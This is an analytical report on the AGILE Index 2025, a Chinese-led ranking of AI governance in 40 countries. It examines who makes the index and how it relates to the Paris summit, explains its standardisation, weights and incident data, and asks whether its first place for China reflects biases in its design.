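# The AGILE Index 2025: a Chinese-led comparison of AI governance in 40 countries

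## What was published in 2025, and what came out around the Paris summit?

The AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, scores countries on how they govern artificial intelligence. The score covers a country's AI laws, strategies and public bodies, the size of its AI industry, its recorded harmful AI incidents, and public attitudes to the technology. A group of Beijing institutes under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compiles the index. A World Economic Forum article, *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), places it alongside the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, Oxford Insights' AI Readiness Index, Stanford University's AI Index Report and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index.

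Zeng's team published two reports in 2025, each covering 40 countries. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 7 February as the release date of version 1.0.0, three days before the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February. It scores only how ready each country is for the safety risks of AI. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which covers AI governance in general, came five months later. A pre-release version opened for preview on 8 July, and Zeng and colleagues submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 10 July and revised it on 30 July.

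The two are easy to confuse. All eleven people who wrote the safety index also signed the July report, along with two others. The safety index has "AGILE Index" in its subtitle because the team built it on the AGILE framework, and some of its scoring is explained only in the AGILE Index's appendix. A third document adds to the confusion. The first edition of the AGILE Index, which Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) published as *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, covers 14 countries and came out on 4 February 2024. The team did not post it to arXiv until 21 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit closed, and its title there, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index)* (2025), still had no year in the revision of 4 March. Anyone looking for "the AGILE Index" that spring would have found a paper dated February 2025 that covered the 2024 edition's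 countries.

| Report | Released | Countries | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2024 | 4 February 2024 (on arXiv 21 February 2025) | 14 | AI governance in general |
| Global Index for AI Safety | 7 February 2025 | 40 | Readiness for AI safety risks |
| AGILE Index 2025 | Preview 8 July 2025 (on arXiv 10 July, revised 30 July) | 40 | AI governance in general |

A mix-up has consequences, since the United States comes first in the safety index and China in the AGILE Index 2025.

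Neither report appears to have had a 2026 edition by early December 2026. A different team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, produced the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's similarly titled *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), which came out on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

### The Paris question

The safety index report's only link to the Paris summit is its date. There seems to be no record, in English or Chinese, of anyone presenting the index at the summit or at the events around it.

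The date of 7 February does fit the summit. The leaders met on 10 and 11 February, but Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives the summit's dates as 6 to 11 February, evidently counting the surrounding events. However, the team had released its first AGILE Index in the first week of February a year earlier, so the timing may have as much to do with its own schedule as with the summit.

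The *Global Index for AI Safety* mentions the Paris summit once, as the last point on a timeline of national AI safety bodies that starts with the British summit of November 2023. It doesn't mention a launch event. It scores countries on cooperation using ten international declarations, commitments and meetings, all from 2023 and 2024.

Zeng, the index's chief author, was in Paris the week of the summit. Iolo ap Dafydd interviewed him in *薛澜:我们掌握 AI 发展方向,全球治理至关重要*, a summit report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, and told viewers that he had "returned to Paris" to discuss how fast some technology corporations were developing AI. His presence gives some support to the idea that the index was launched there, but the interview doesn't establish it.

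The most likely place for a launch would have been the official Chinese side event on 11 February, hosted by the China AI Development and Safety Association. The association is a new alliance of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as the country's counterpart to other states' AI safety institutes. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) covers the event speaker by speaker, from the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but mentions neither Zeng nor an index. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter that follows Chinese work on AI safety closely, also does not mention the index in its account of the summit. It does list Zeng's home institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy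 of Sciences, among the association's founding members.

Four days before the side event, the safety index had already credited China with a national safety institution, the "China AI Development and Safety Network", and dated it to September 2024. This looks like the body that made its public debut in Paris under a slightly different English name. If so, Zeng's team knew of it before the debut, which is unsurprising because they work at a founding member.

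The index could still have been mentioned in a talk, or copies could have been available at the summit, because write-ups of side events focus on the headline speakers and leave out a good deal. But so far nobody has produced evidence that the team launched or presented the index there.

The summit had its own safety report, with a confusingly similar title. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* announced it in January 2025 as the work of about 100 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report's Chinese summary, *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), lists Zeng as China's member of the expert advisory panel. His team also drew on the report for the keywords it used to identify safety papers for its own index. But the index and the report are separate projects, and only the report had a role in preparing the summit.

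If the team was aiming for the Paris summit, it chose an awkward occasion. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the meeting as a shift from the two earlier summits' exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI.

### Who makes the index, and who pays

The AGILE Index 2025 credits four bodies:

- the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence;
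- the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI;
- the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment ("superalignment" being the problem of keeping AI far more capable than people in line with human aims);
- the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The World Economic Forum article's phrase "a consortium of research institutions in China" is accurate but incomplete, because Zeng directs or founded all four. He is founding director of the first, founding dean of the second, and director of the laboratory and of the ethics centre. The twelve researchers under him come from the same small circle: four from Beijing-AISI, three from the laboratory, three from the Institute of Automation and two from the Center for Long-term AI. The consortium is better seen as one research group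 than as four institutions checking each other's work.

Zeng has served on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI and on expert groups of UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He also sits on national committees of the Chinese government, one of the governments whose AI policy he grades. He is a board member of the National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI and of the AI ethics sub-committee of the national committee on ethics in science and technology.

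Zeng and colleagues name two funders for the July report, the National Science and Technology Major Project of China and the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission. Both also funded the safety index. The 2024 edition had only the national grant and credited only two institutes, the Center for Long-term AI and the ethics centre. The second edition added the city's funding and the two institutes with Beijing in their names.

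Most countries fund academic research with public money, and a grant is not evidence about the scores. Zeng's statements show a clearer connection to official thinking. When the first edition came out, he told the Global Times, in *Chinese researchers release AI governance index, with China ranking in first echelon* (2024), that global AI governance should have the United Nations at its core and respect each country's sovereignty over its own development and governance. Concordia AI reports that Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, also argued at Davos in January 2025 for a central UN role. Many people outside China hold the same view.

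### The principle behind the index

Both editions start from the rule that "the level of governance should match the level of development." According to the 2024 edition, too little governance lets AI develop without control and harm society, while too much stifles innovation. The right amount therefore depends on how much AI a country has, and it should grow as the technology does. The 2025 edition adds that AI passes through phases of innovation and that governance has to adapt at each one.

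A quarter of the AGILE Index's top-level headings concern the size of a country's AI sector, because the index compares each country's governance with its level of AI development.

However, the overall score does not fit the matching rule well. Testing for a match would mean measuring the gap between a country's rules and its AI activity. The overall score counts AI activity as a merit, so a country can rise, other things being equal, by building more AI without passing any rules. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged this in the first edition, where they attributed the high totals of China and India, relative to income per head, partly to the two countries' level of AI development. The 2025 edition's grouping of countries into types reflects the idea of matching better. One type, the "Governance Shortfallers", is for countries whose AI has developed faster than their rules.

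### From 14 countries to 40

The first edition covered 14 countries: the Group of Seven (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and Italy), the five BRICS members of the time (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Nine were rich and five were middle-income, and most were large. The 2025 edition covers exactly 40 countries, although the World Economic Forum article gives the number as "more than 40". The additions include South Korea, the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland, Israel and New Zealand. Only the original 14 have scores in both editions, so a rise or fall between 2024 and 2025 can be measured only for them.

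The measurements changed too, though less. The number of indicators rose from 39 to 43. The team added more than 20 data sources, updated its figures through 2024 where newer ones existed, and added data on generative AI, which produces text and images.

An indicator is a single thing that the team measures. Related indicators make up a dimension, and related dimensions make up a pillar. In the first edition, for example, the AI development pillar included an infrastructure dimension with two indicators, the number of data centres that rent out space and the computing speed of the country's supercomputers, each measured both in total and per person. The 2025 edition has 4 pillars, 17 dimensions (one fewer than before) and 43 indicators. The Global Index for AI Safety uses the same terms for a different structure of 6 pillars and 12 dimensions, so "Pillar 2" in one report is unrelated to "Pillar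 2" in the other.

The four pillars of the AGILE Index have covered the same subjects in each edition. One of them, AI Development Level, measures the amount of AI research, infrastructure and business in a country.

The AI Governance Environment pillar covers the pressure on a government and its general ability to cope. It combines recorded AI incidents with broad ratings of how well the country is run and its progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A high score means a light burden, so incidents lower a country's score. In the first edition, this pillar had only three indicators, compared with nine for development.

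AI Governance Instruments covers the strategies, governing bodies, principles, impact assessments, standards and laws a state has put in place, along with its participation in international efforts. Eleven of the first edition's fifteen indicators under this heading measured whether something existed, such as a national AI law or a set of official principles.

Of the index's four pillars, AI Governance Effectiveness has the most misleading name. Zeng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would reflect how well a country implements its governance instruments. But its indicators covered the public's AI skills and awareness, public and corporate trust in AI, the share of women among AI authors and graduates, access for disadvantaged groups, open models and datasets, and research on AI governance and on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. They did not count inspections, fines or court cases.

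## How does the index turn 43 indicators into one score?

Zeng and colleagues convert each raw figure into a score between 0 and 100. They then take the simple average of the indicators in each dimension, of the dimensions in each pillar, and of the pillars to get the total score. Because they set no weights by hand, an indicator's weight depends on how many others share its dimension and how many dimensions share its pillar, so the weights are very uneven.

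### Putting the figures on one scale

The raw data are mostly counts (papers, patents, data centres, incidents), survey answers, ratings by bodies such as the World Bank, and yes-or-no findings on laws and strategies, which the team gathered from public documents up to March 2025. Some of the counts involve estimates. The team assigned papers to countries by the address of the author's institution or, where the paper gave no address, by the author's network of collaborators. It inferred authors' gender from their names and assumed that 22.9% of those whose names were inconclusive were women.

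Patents and survey percentages have no common unit, so the team standardises each set of figures:

score = 25 × (value − mean) / standard deviation + 50

The standard deviation measures how widely countries' values spread around the average. A country at the average scores 50, and a country one standard deviation above it scores 75. The team limits scores to between 0 and 100, so any country more than two standard deviations above the average gets 100.

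Both editions mistakenly call the divisor the "variance". A worked table in the 2024 edition shows that it is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The table covers the number of important machine-learning systems in 14 countries, with a mean of 32.1 and a standard deviation of 67.0. China had 44 systems, so dividing by the standard deviation gives it a score of 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50 = 54.4, which matches the 54 in the table. Dividing by the variance would have put all 14 countries between 49 and 52.

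The same table shows why the simple formula works badly for skewed data. The United States had 255 systems, which stretched the scale so far that Japan, with two, scored only one point more than Russia, with one. For figures like these the team uses a "percentile-fit" version, which standardises in rounds. The written description is short and hard to follow, but the numbers in the table fit this procedure:

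1. Standardise all the countries. Those above 75 keep their scores and drop out.
2. Standardise the rest among themselves and multiply by 0.75. Those above 50 keep their scores and drop out.
3. Do the same again, multiplying by 0.5. Those above 25 keep their scores and drop out.
4. Standardise whoever is left and multiply by 0.25.

For example, once the United States is removed after the first round, the mean falls to 15 and the standard deviation to about 20. The United Kingdom's 54 systems then give it a score of 98.5, three quarters of which is 74.

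| Country | Systems | Simple score | Percentile-fit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 74 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 49 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 15 |
| Russia | 1 | 38 | 11 |

This separates the lower-ranked countries much better but also makes their scores more sensitive to small errors. One extra system added about four points to Russia's score, while the ten-system gap between China and the United Kingdom produced a nine-point difference.

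The team also adjusts many of the counts for size by averaging two scores, one for the total and one for the figure per person or relative to GDP. In its example, a country that scores 5 for the total and 3 for the ratio gets 4.

### The weights

After averaging the indicators in a dimension, the team standardises the result again to bring the dimension's mean back to 50. It skips this step for scores based on "survey indicators and tools", where "tools" presumably means the governance instruments. It also reverses the incident score by subtracting it from 100.

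The 2025 results do not fit this description. If both dimensions of the Governance Environment pillar had a mean of 50, the pillar's mean would be about 50 too, but high-income countries average 71 and the others average 72. On AI Development Level, the two groups average 48 and 24, so the overall mean is below 50. The cut-off at 0 and 100 can move a mean by a few points, but not by 20. Either the team skipped the step for some dimensions or it did something the appendix leaves out.

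The nominal weights are easier to establish, because they follow from the structure:

| Pillar | Dimensions | Indicators | Weight of each dimension | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Level | 3 | 9 | 1/12 | 1/48 to 1/24 |
| AI Governance Environment | 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/24 to 1/8 |
| AI Governance Instruments | 7 | 13 | 1/28 | 1/112 to 1/28 |
| AI Governance Effectiveness | 5 | 17 | 1/20 | 1/100 to 1/40 |

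AI incidents are the only indicator in their dimension, which is one of two in its pillar, so they carry 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the total. The indicator for a comprehensive AI law is one of three in its dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, so it carries 1/4 × 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/84. A country whose score on the AI law indicator falls from 100 to 50 loses about 0.6 points overall. Going from the best possible incident score to the worst would lower its total by 12.5 points, more than the width of the index's middle tier (50 to 60).

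An indicator's real influence also depends on how much countries differ on it. All 40 countries have a national AI strategy, so the indicator for having one adds the same 0.9 points to every total and cannot affect the ranking. Among the pillars, AI Development Level and AI Governance Instruments have the widest spreads. Development scores run from 9.2 to 94.2, and instrument scores run from 10.7 to 99.9. These gaps are worth 21 and 22 points in the total, respectively.

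Equal averaging is common in this field. According to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund also use it, while Tortoise Media and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool assign weights. Stanford also lets users change its weights. Equal averaging avoids arguments over which subject matters most, but it is still a choice about weights. Here it makes incident counts worth ten times as much as a comprehensive AI law, and it's hard to see why anyone would choose that ratio deliberately.

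### How strategies and laws earn points

The team scores strategies and laws by fixed rules:

| Indicator | 100 points | 50 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four strategy indicators | Yes | – | No, or no strategy |
| Comprehensive AI law | In force, nationally or through a regional law | Approved but not in force, or a published draft | No published draft, or only a regional draft |
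| Law on one field of AI | Published | – | None |
| Data protection law covering AI | In place | – | None |

The four strategy indicators measure whether a country has a strategy and whether that strategy includes an implementation plan, covers training and covers ethics. To count as having a plan, the strategy must contain measurable targets or specific, practical actions. Vague aims earn no credit. A country gets no extra credit for publishing several strategies.

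A comprehensive law must be national, made specifically for AI, and about AI in general. Rules on self-driving cars or generative AI count under the second law indicator instead. Because legal systems differ, the team accepts any binding document, including executive orders and court precedents. Announcing a planned law is not enough, so Indonesia, which has no public draft, gets 0.

The line between 50 and 100 produces some odd results, because a law can earn 100 while most of it does not yet apply. South Korea had passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 but got 50 because the act was not yet in force. EU members qualify for 100 through the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), only the act's bans on certain practices and its provisions on AI literacy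 applied from February 2025, a month before the index's data closed.

How the index scores US legislation is also unclear. The appendix uses the United States as an example of a country with 100 points for a comprehensive law, yet Zeng and colleagues say it fell to second place, behind China, mainly because of a lower score on AI legislation. The example may predate January 2025, when the new administration revoked Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.

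### What the score rewards

AI development makes up a quarter of the total score, but a large AI sector also helps a country elsewhere in the index. Of the five effectiveness dimensions, one covers open models and code, and another covers research papers on governance, safety and sustainable development. Together these two make up another tenth of the total, and countries with many AI researchers have an advantage on both. Incidents have the opposite effect on the score, because more can go wrong in a country that uses more AI.

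On the law indicators, a country gets the same 100 points for having a law regardless of how demanding the law is, how large a staff its regulator has, or whether anyone has ever been fined. Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but it sets no fines or criminal penalties for companies. Under the index's rules, it would earn as many points as the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some practices and puts binding duties on high-risk systems. Prabhakar and colleagues argue for scoring legal force separately from the detail of a policy, and for keeping economic capacity out of the policy score.

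Their own framework also evaluates policies on paper, so it doesn't solve the enforcement problem. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) goes further by assessing the quality of government frameworks as well as their existence, looking for evidence that governments have implemented them, and recording government uses of AI that threaten human rights. But its makers concede that a country engaged in serious violations may score relatively well. Evidence of enforcement is expensive to collect and hard to compare across legal systems. Those difficulties make it reasonable for a small team to start with whether laws exist, but they are a weaker reason to present the result as a measure of governance as a whole.

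### Incidents and the press

The indicator with the most weight relies largely on news coverage. It combines data from four databases: the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Governance Observatory.

The OECD monitor collects its cases from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, until November 2024 software searched English-language articles for sentences describing an AI incident. In a validation test, 89% of the cases the software flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real incidents in the sample. However, it could not find incidents that no English-language article had reported.

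The method has since changed. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models now sort the news into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The models describe each case, including where it happened, using articles from outlets that rank highly in their own countries, partly to make geographical representation fairer. This may reduce the bias, but the source is still the news, and the OECD acknowledges that its cases are probably only some of what happens.

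Researchers who work with these databases describe the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that three of the four sources rely mainly on English-language reporting. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

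The distribution in the 2024 edition is consistent with this. Among the 14 countries, the United States had 67% of incidents, China 9.3%, the United Kingdom 6.5%, India 3.7% and Canada 3.5%. Four of those five have a large English-language press. Japan, with a much bigger economy than Canada's, had 1.2%. However, these figures can't show whether a country's higher share comes from heavier reporting, heavier use of AI or more harmful AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about all raw incident counts and warns against treating missing data as an absence of harm.

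The AGILE Index 2025 divides each country's AI incidents by its GDP, which roughly adjusts for the scale of AI use, and then averages that ratio with the unadjusted total. Neither figure corrects for differences in reporting, so a country whose press rarely covers AI failures, for whatever reason, gets a better governance score.

### Filling the gaps

The team lacks data for some countries. If it has a figure from the previous year, it multiplies that figure by the indicator's average growth rate across all countries. Otherwise it uses the country's own scores. A missing item takes the score of the rest of its indicator, a missing indicator takes the score of its dimension, and a missing dimension takes the score of its pillar.

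Filling gaps this way adds no information, because it has the same effect as leaving out the missing indicator and giving the others more weight. For example, if a country scores 60 and 80 on two indicators and has no data for a third, the team fills in 70, and the average remains 70.

Missing data matters most for public opinion. Much of the data on attitudes comes from a 2024 Ipsos survey of online adults in 32 countries, so at least eight of the index's 40 countries have no results from it. The survey is the only source for the indicators on trust in AI and expectations of its effects. If a country wasn't surveyed and has no earlier figures, the team has to estimate public trust from other data on social acceptance of AI. That may be an OECD question on whether AI will improve people's lives, or a 2022 IBM survey of how many companies had adopted AI. The IBM survey is a poor substitute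 because companies can adopt a technology that the public distrusts.

Zeng and colleagues defend the method mainly by arguing that combining several sources for an indicator makes it less dependent on errors in any one of them, and that ratios allow fairer comparisons between large and small countries. Both are sound practice, but some indicators have only one source. Data on private investment in AI come only from Stanford's AI Index Report. Data on public discussion of AI come only from Google Trends, which is an awkward measure for China because the government blocks Google there.

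Neither edition reports a robustness test, such as recalculating the ranking with different weights or without the incident indicator. The 2024 edition says "experiments" showed that its method of filling gaps in the data did not raise or lower scores too much, but it gives no results. The 2025 edition replaced that method.

### Comparing 2024 with 2025

In 2024, a score of 50 meant average among 14 countries. The 2025 index compares 40 countries, so a country's standardised scores can change even if the country itself hasn't.

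The index also changed how it identifies papers on AI governance. These made up 3–4% of all AI papers in the 2024 edition and about 14% in the 2025 edition. Most of the difference must come from the method, because the 2025 edition's series already stands at 10.4% in 2020. For the first edition, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" and "ethics", then used language models to remove irrelevant papers. For the second, it searched only titles and mentions no such filter, but its wider list of words included "privacy" and "transparency", so a technical paper on protecting privacy in machine learning can now count as governance research.

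The rules for scoring laws also changed. The 2024 edition had four law indicators, including one for consumer protection, and ignored regional legislation. The 2025 edition has three and gives EU members credit for the AI Act. In 2024 the team counted India's Information Technology Act of 2000 as a national law on AI, but the new rules normally exclude general technology laws. China's 2023 measures on generative AI were on the same list, but would now count as a law on one field. The team also added nine indicators and dropped several others, such as the size of a country's AI budget. For the original 14 countries, ranks are safer to compare between editions than scores because they don't depend on the average, but a rule change that helps France and hurts India can still alter them.

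## Which countries lead, and how do regions and income groups differ?

China ranks first in the AGILE Index 2025 and the United States second. Zeng and colleagues divide the 40 countries into three tiers. China, the United States and Germany are among the countries in the first tier, above 60 points. The Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden are in the second, between 50 and 60. The third, below 50, presumably includes Brazil and South Africa, which Zeng and colleagues describe as lower-tier. The cut-offs are round numbers, so countries just above and just below one may hardly differ.

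Among the 14 countries from the first edition, the order changed noticeably at the top, where Singapore and Canada moved a good deal, but very little at the bottom. This is unsurprising given the 2024 scores, in which Zeng and colleagues gave the United States 72.3, China 68.5, Singapore 66.4, Canada 64.9, Germany 62.6 and the United Kingdom 61.4. Below the United States, each country was within about two points of the next, so a small change in the data or the rules could reorder them. Russia (42.7), Brazil (37.9) and South Africa (34.4) were further apart. South Africa has since published its first national AI strategy, which can add up to 3.6 points to a country's total, but its rank hardly moved.

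### Four types of country

Countries with the same total score can have different scores on the four pillars, so Zeng and colleagues also group the 40 countries by their pattern of pillar scores.

| Type | Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All-round Leaders | High and even scores on all four pillars | United States, Singapore, China, United Kingdom |
| Governance Overachievers | Strong environment and instruments, weaker AI development and effectiveness | France, South Korea, Canada |
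| Governance Shortfallers | AI development ahead of governance instruments | Ireland, Israel, New Zealand |
| Foundation Seekers | Lower scores on all four pillars, especially development and instruments | India, South Africa |

Ireland and France end up in opposite groups, even though both, as EU members, qualify for full marks for a comprehensive AI law through the EU's AI Act. That law is worth only 1/21 of the instruments pillar, or about five points out of 100. The rest depends on things like governing bodies, impact assessments, standards and international engagement. Only France, Japan and South Korea took part in every international initiative the index counts.

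The "All-round Leaders" label is harder to accept. The 2024 edition put China, the United States and the United Kingdom in a separate group because they scored well overall but poorly on governance environment. The 2025 edition describes the same three as scoring evenly on all four pillars, yet it places China towards the bottom on overall governance readiness, which is half of the environment pillar. China could still score highly on that pillar, but only with a very good result on AI incidents, the other half.

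India's 2025 label, Foundation Seeker, is also odd, because in 2024 the country scored 66 on governance effectiveness, second only to China among the 14 countries. Its 2025 scores are relatively low throughout, but the averages and the indicators both changed between the editions, so the new label is not evidence that India's governance of AI collapsed.

### How did China overtake the United States?

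The United States led China by 3.8 points in 2024 but has since fallen to second place. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation", such as the repeal of Executive Order 14110. They say the country now scores lower on that indicator because it is drafting new comprehensive legislation. However, the report's scoring rules still use the United States as an example of a country with full marks.

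If the explanation is right and the rules are out of date, cutting the United States' score on one legislation indicator from 100 to 50, the score for a draft law, would lower its total by only 0.6 points. Cutting it to zero would lower the total by 1.2 points. Scoring zero instead of 100 on all three legislation indicators would lower it by 3.6 points, slightly less than the United States' lead in 2024.

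Zeng and colleagues list China among the countries still drafting a national AI law, so it can score at most 50 points on this indicator. If the United States also dropped to 50, it lost its lead over China on comprehensive legislation but did not fall behind.

The legislation score cannot account for most of the change, though it could still have decided the order if the two countries were almost level in 2025 for other reasons. Those reasons probably include the index's own revisions. Two of the nine new indicators use the Ipsos survey to measure trust in AI and expectations of its effects. China's public is among the most favourable in that survey, and the American public is among the more cautious. The larger sample may matter too. Scores are capped at 100, so where both countries are far above the 40-country average, the index no longer captures the gap between them. This would hurt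 the United States most on measures where its lead is large, such as private investment and computing power.

Zeng and colleagues also credit China with "more consistent and stable AI governance policies". None of the 43 indicators measures consistency or stability, so this is their interpretation rather than a result of the index.

### Rich and middle-income countries

Countries with a higher GDP per person tend to score higher, though some poorer countries do well and some rich ones do not. Zeng and colleagues give average pillar scores for high-income and middle-income countries, with the latter combining the World Bank's upper-middle and lower-middle categories. Each pillar is a quarter of the total score, so it contributes a quarter of the difference between the two groups' averages on that pillar to the overall gap.

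| Pillar | High-income | Middle-income | Difference | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Level | 48 | 24 | +24 | +6.0 |
| AI Governance Environment | 71 | 72 | −1 | −0.25 |
| AI Governance Instruments | 58 | 38 | +20 | +5.0 |
| AI Governance Effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | +10 | +10.0 |

The average high-income country is in the second tier and the average middle-income country is in the third. But more than half of the ten-point gap between them comes from the size of countries' AI sectors. On the three governance pillars alone, high-income countries average about 57 and middle-income countries about 52.

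China narrows the gap between the income groups because the World Bank classes it as upper-middle-income. The middle-income group has only about a dozen members, so China's score of more than 60 raises the group's average by more than a point. Without China, the gap would be at least 11 points.

As a group, middle-income countries score one point higher than rich countries on governance environment because they have fewer recorded AI incidents, which does not necessarily mean that their AI is safer. Rich countries usually do better on overall governance readiness, with Denmark and Finland among the strongest, but the difference in recorded incidents outweighs that advantage.

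Middle-income countries lead on effectiveness largely because of public opinion. Trust in AI is higher in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico than in Sweden, the United States, France, Belgium or Canada. People in poorer countries are also more likely to say they understand AI and know which products use it. South Korea and Singapore are exceptions among rich countries, with more awareness than their income would predict.

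These answers are weak evidence of effective governance. People can feel well informed about AI when they aren't, and can trust a company that misuses their data. The survey also covered only people who were online, and they are less typical of the whole population in countries where fewer people have internet access. The same pillar also counts internet use among older people and low-income households, which generally rises with national income, although the United States, Australia and Israel do worse than expected.

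A few large countries may also account for much of the lead. In 2024, the five BRICS countries averaged 51 on effectiveness, against 44 for the nine high-income countries. The BRICS average was higher because of China, which scored 82, and India, which scored 66. Brazil, Russia and South Africa averaged only about 36.

### The "40 percentage points" claim

The World Economic Forum article claims a much larger gap, with rich countries over 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in "regulatory implementation capacity" on the AGILE Index's "institutional dimension".

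The index has no dimension or indicator with either name. The largest gap between the two income groups on any pillar is 24 points, on AI development. The gap on governance instruments, the pillar closest to the article's description, is 20 points. Zeng and colleagues also chart the averages for each dimension, and one of the seven dimensions under instruments could have a 40-point gap even though the pillar's overall gap is smaller. Legislation is a plausible candidate, since every EU member gets full marks for a comprehensive law. But a gap in legislation would still only reflect what countries have on paper. Effectiveness is the pillar meant to reflect implementation, and middle-income countries score higher on it.

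The article's explanation for the success of Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea has a similar problem. The explanation is that these countries use "agile mechanisms" such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The 2025 edition dropped the 2024 edition's indicator for sandboxes, so having them no longer earns a country points directly.

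There is probably a gap in implementation. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from the EU-Africa Chamber, cites the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which does look for evidence that governments carry out their policies. The index found such evidence for 55% of active frameworks overall and 45% of those in the Global South. Because the overall figure includes the Global South, the gap with richer countries must be more than ten points, but these figures don't show its exact size. Weak implementation is also common well beyond middle-income countries.

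### Regions

Zeng and colleagues do not rank regions, and such a ranking would be hard to interpret because Europe has by far the most countries in the sample. The 40 countries include 14 EU members plus Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Russia, for a total of 18 European countries (45%).

The Asian countries in the index include China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The Latin American ones include Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Peru, and the Middle Eastern ones include Israel, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa is the only African country that Zeng and colleagues mention. All 34 countries they name are among the 40 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, so the two reports probably cover the same countries.

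The index includes no low-income countries, so the "poorer" half of every comparison consists mostly of large or fairly prosperous economies. AI policy is also spreading outside this sample. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and activity has since spread in sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia.

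Among the 40 countries, AI development is heavily concentrated in China and the United States, which together have about 60% of AI publications, active researchers and recently developed large-scale AI systems. European countries have narrower strengths, such as Germany's 5.7% of AI publications and the United Kingdom's 6.7% of newly funded AI companies. Europe does better in open-source software, where Germany, the Netherlands and Norway account for about a third of contributions to popular AI projects. Norway's 8.8% share is nearly as large as China's 9.5%, which suggests that a few very active developers can greatly increase a small country's share.

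The Fudan University index of July 2026 does compare regions, also with a sample of 40. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance found that North America had the highest average on all four dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Europe was strong on responsibility but weak on capability, much like the Governance Overachievers in the AGILE Index. The Asia-Pacific region had some of the strongest countries and some of the weakest, while Latin America, the Middle East and Africa generally lacked capability. The two indexes agree less about individual countries. India, a Foundation Seeker in the AGILE Index, is in Fudan's second tier with 48.0 points, ahead of Japan with 45.2.

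### Is the ranking biased towards China?

The AGILE Index 2025 ranks China first. The same team had earlier ranked the United States first twice, in 2024 and in the safety index, which counts against the suspicion that it simply set out to put China on top. That suspicion is natural because the team is Chinese and publicly funded, and its leader sits on government committees.

The design of the index is a better place to look for bias. Several of its choices do help China:

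- Social acceptance of AI is worth a twentieth of the total, so a 20-point lead on it adds one point.
- China has 50.3% of the influential open models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, against 24.8% for the United States. The team used the site's "trending" lists as of March 2025, which depend on what is popular at the time.
- Patents count by number. China holds 65% of granted patents on generative AI and the United States about 12%.
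- The incident indicator relies heavily on English-language news, and an eight-point advantage on it is worth a full point.

Other choices work against China. For many counts, half of the score depends on the figure per person, which puts a country of 1.4 billion people at a disadvantage. The United States is far ahead on supercomputing, data centres and private investment, and accounts for 30% of the contributions to popular open-source AI projects. Research volume gives China an advantage over most countries, but the United States publishes slightly more of the papers on AI governance, with 28% compared with China's 26%.

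Most of these choices are defensible individually. Public trust and open models are reasonable things to measure, and Western indexes use patents too. But the first place may depend on these choices, and the team reports no test of whether it does. The incident indicator is the most doubtful because it has a large weight and the error in its data probably favours China. That error could affect the result even if nobody intended to help China.

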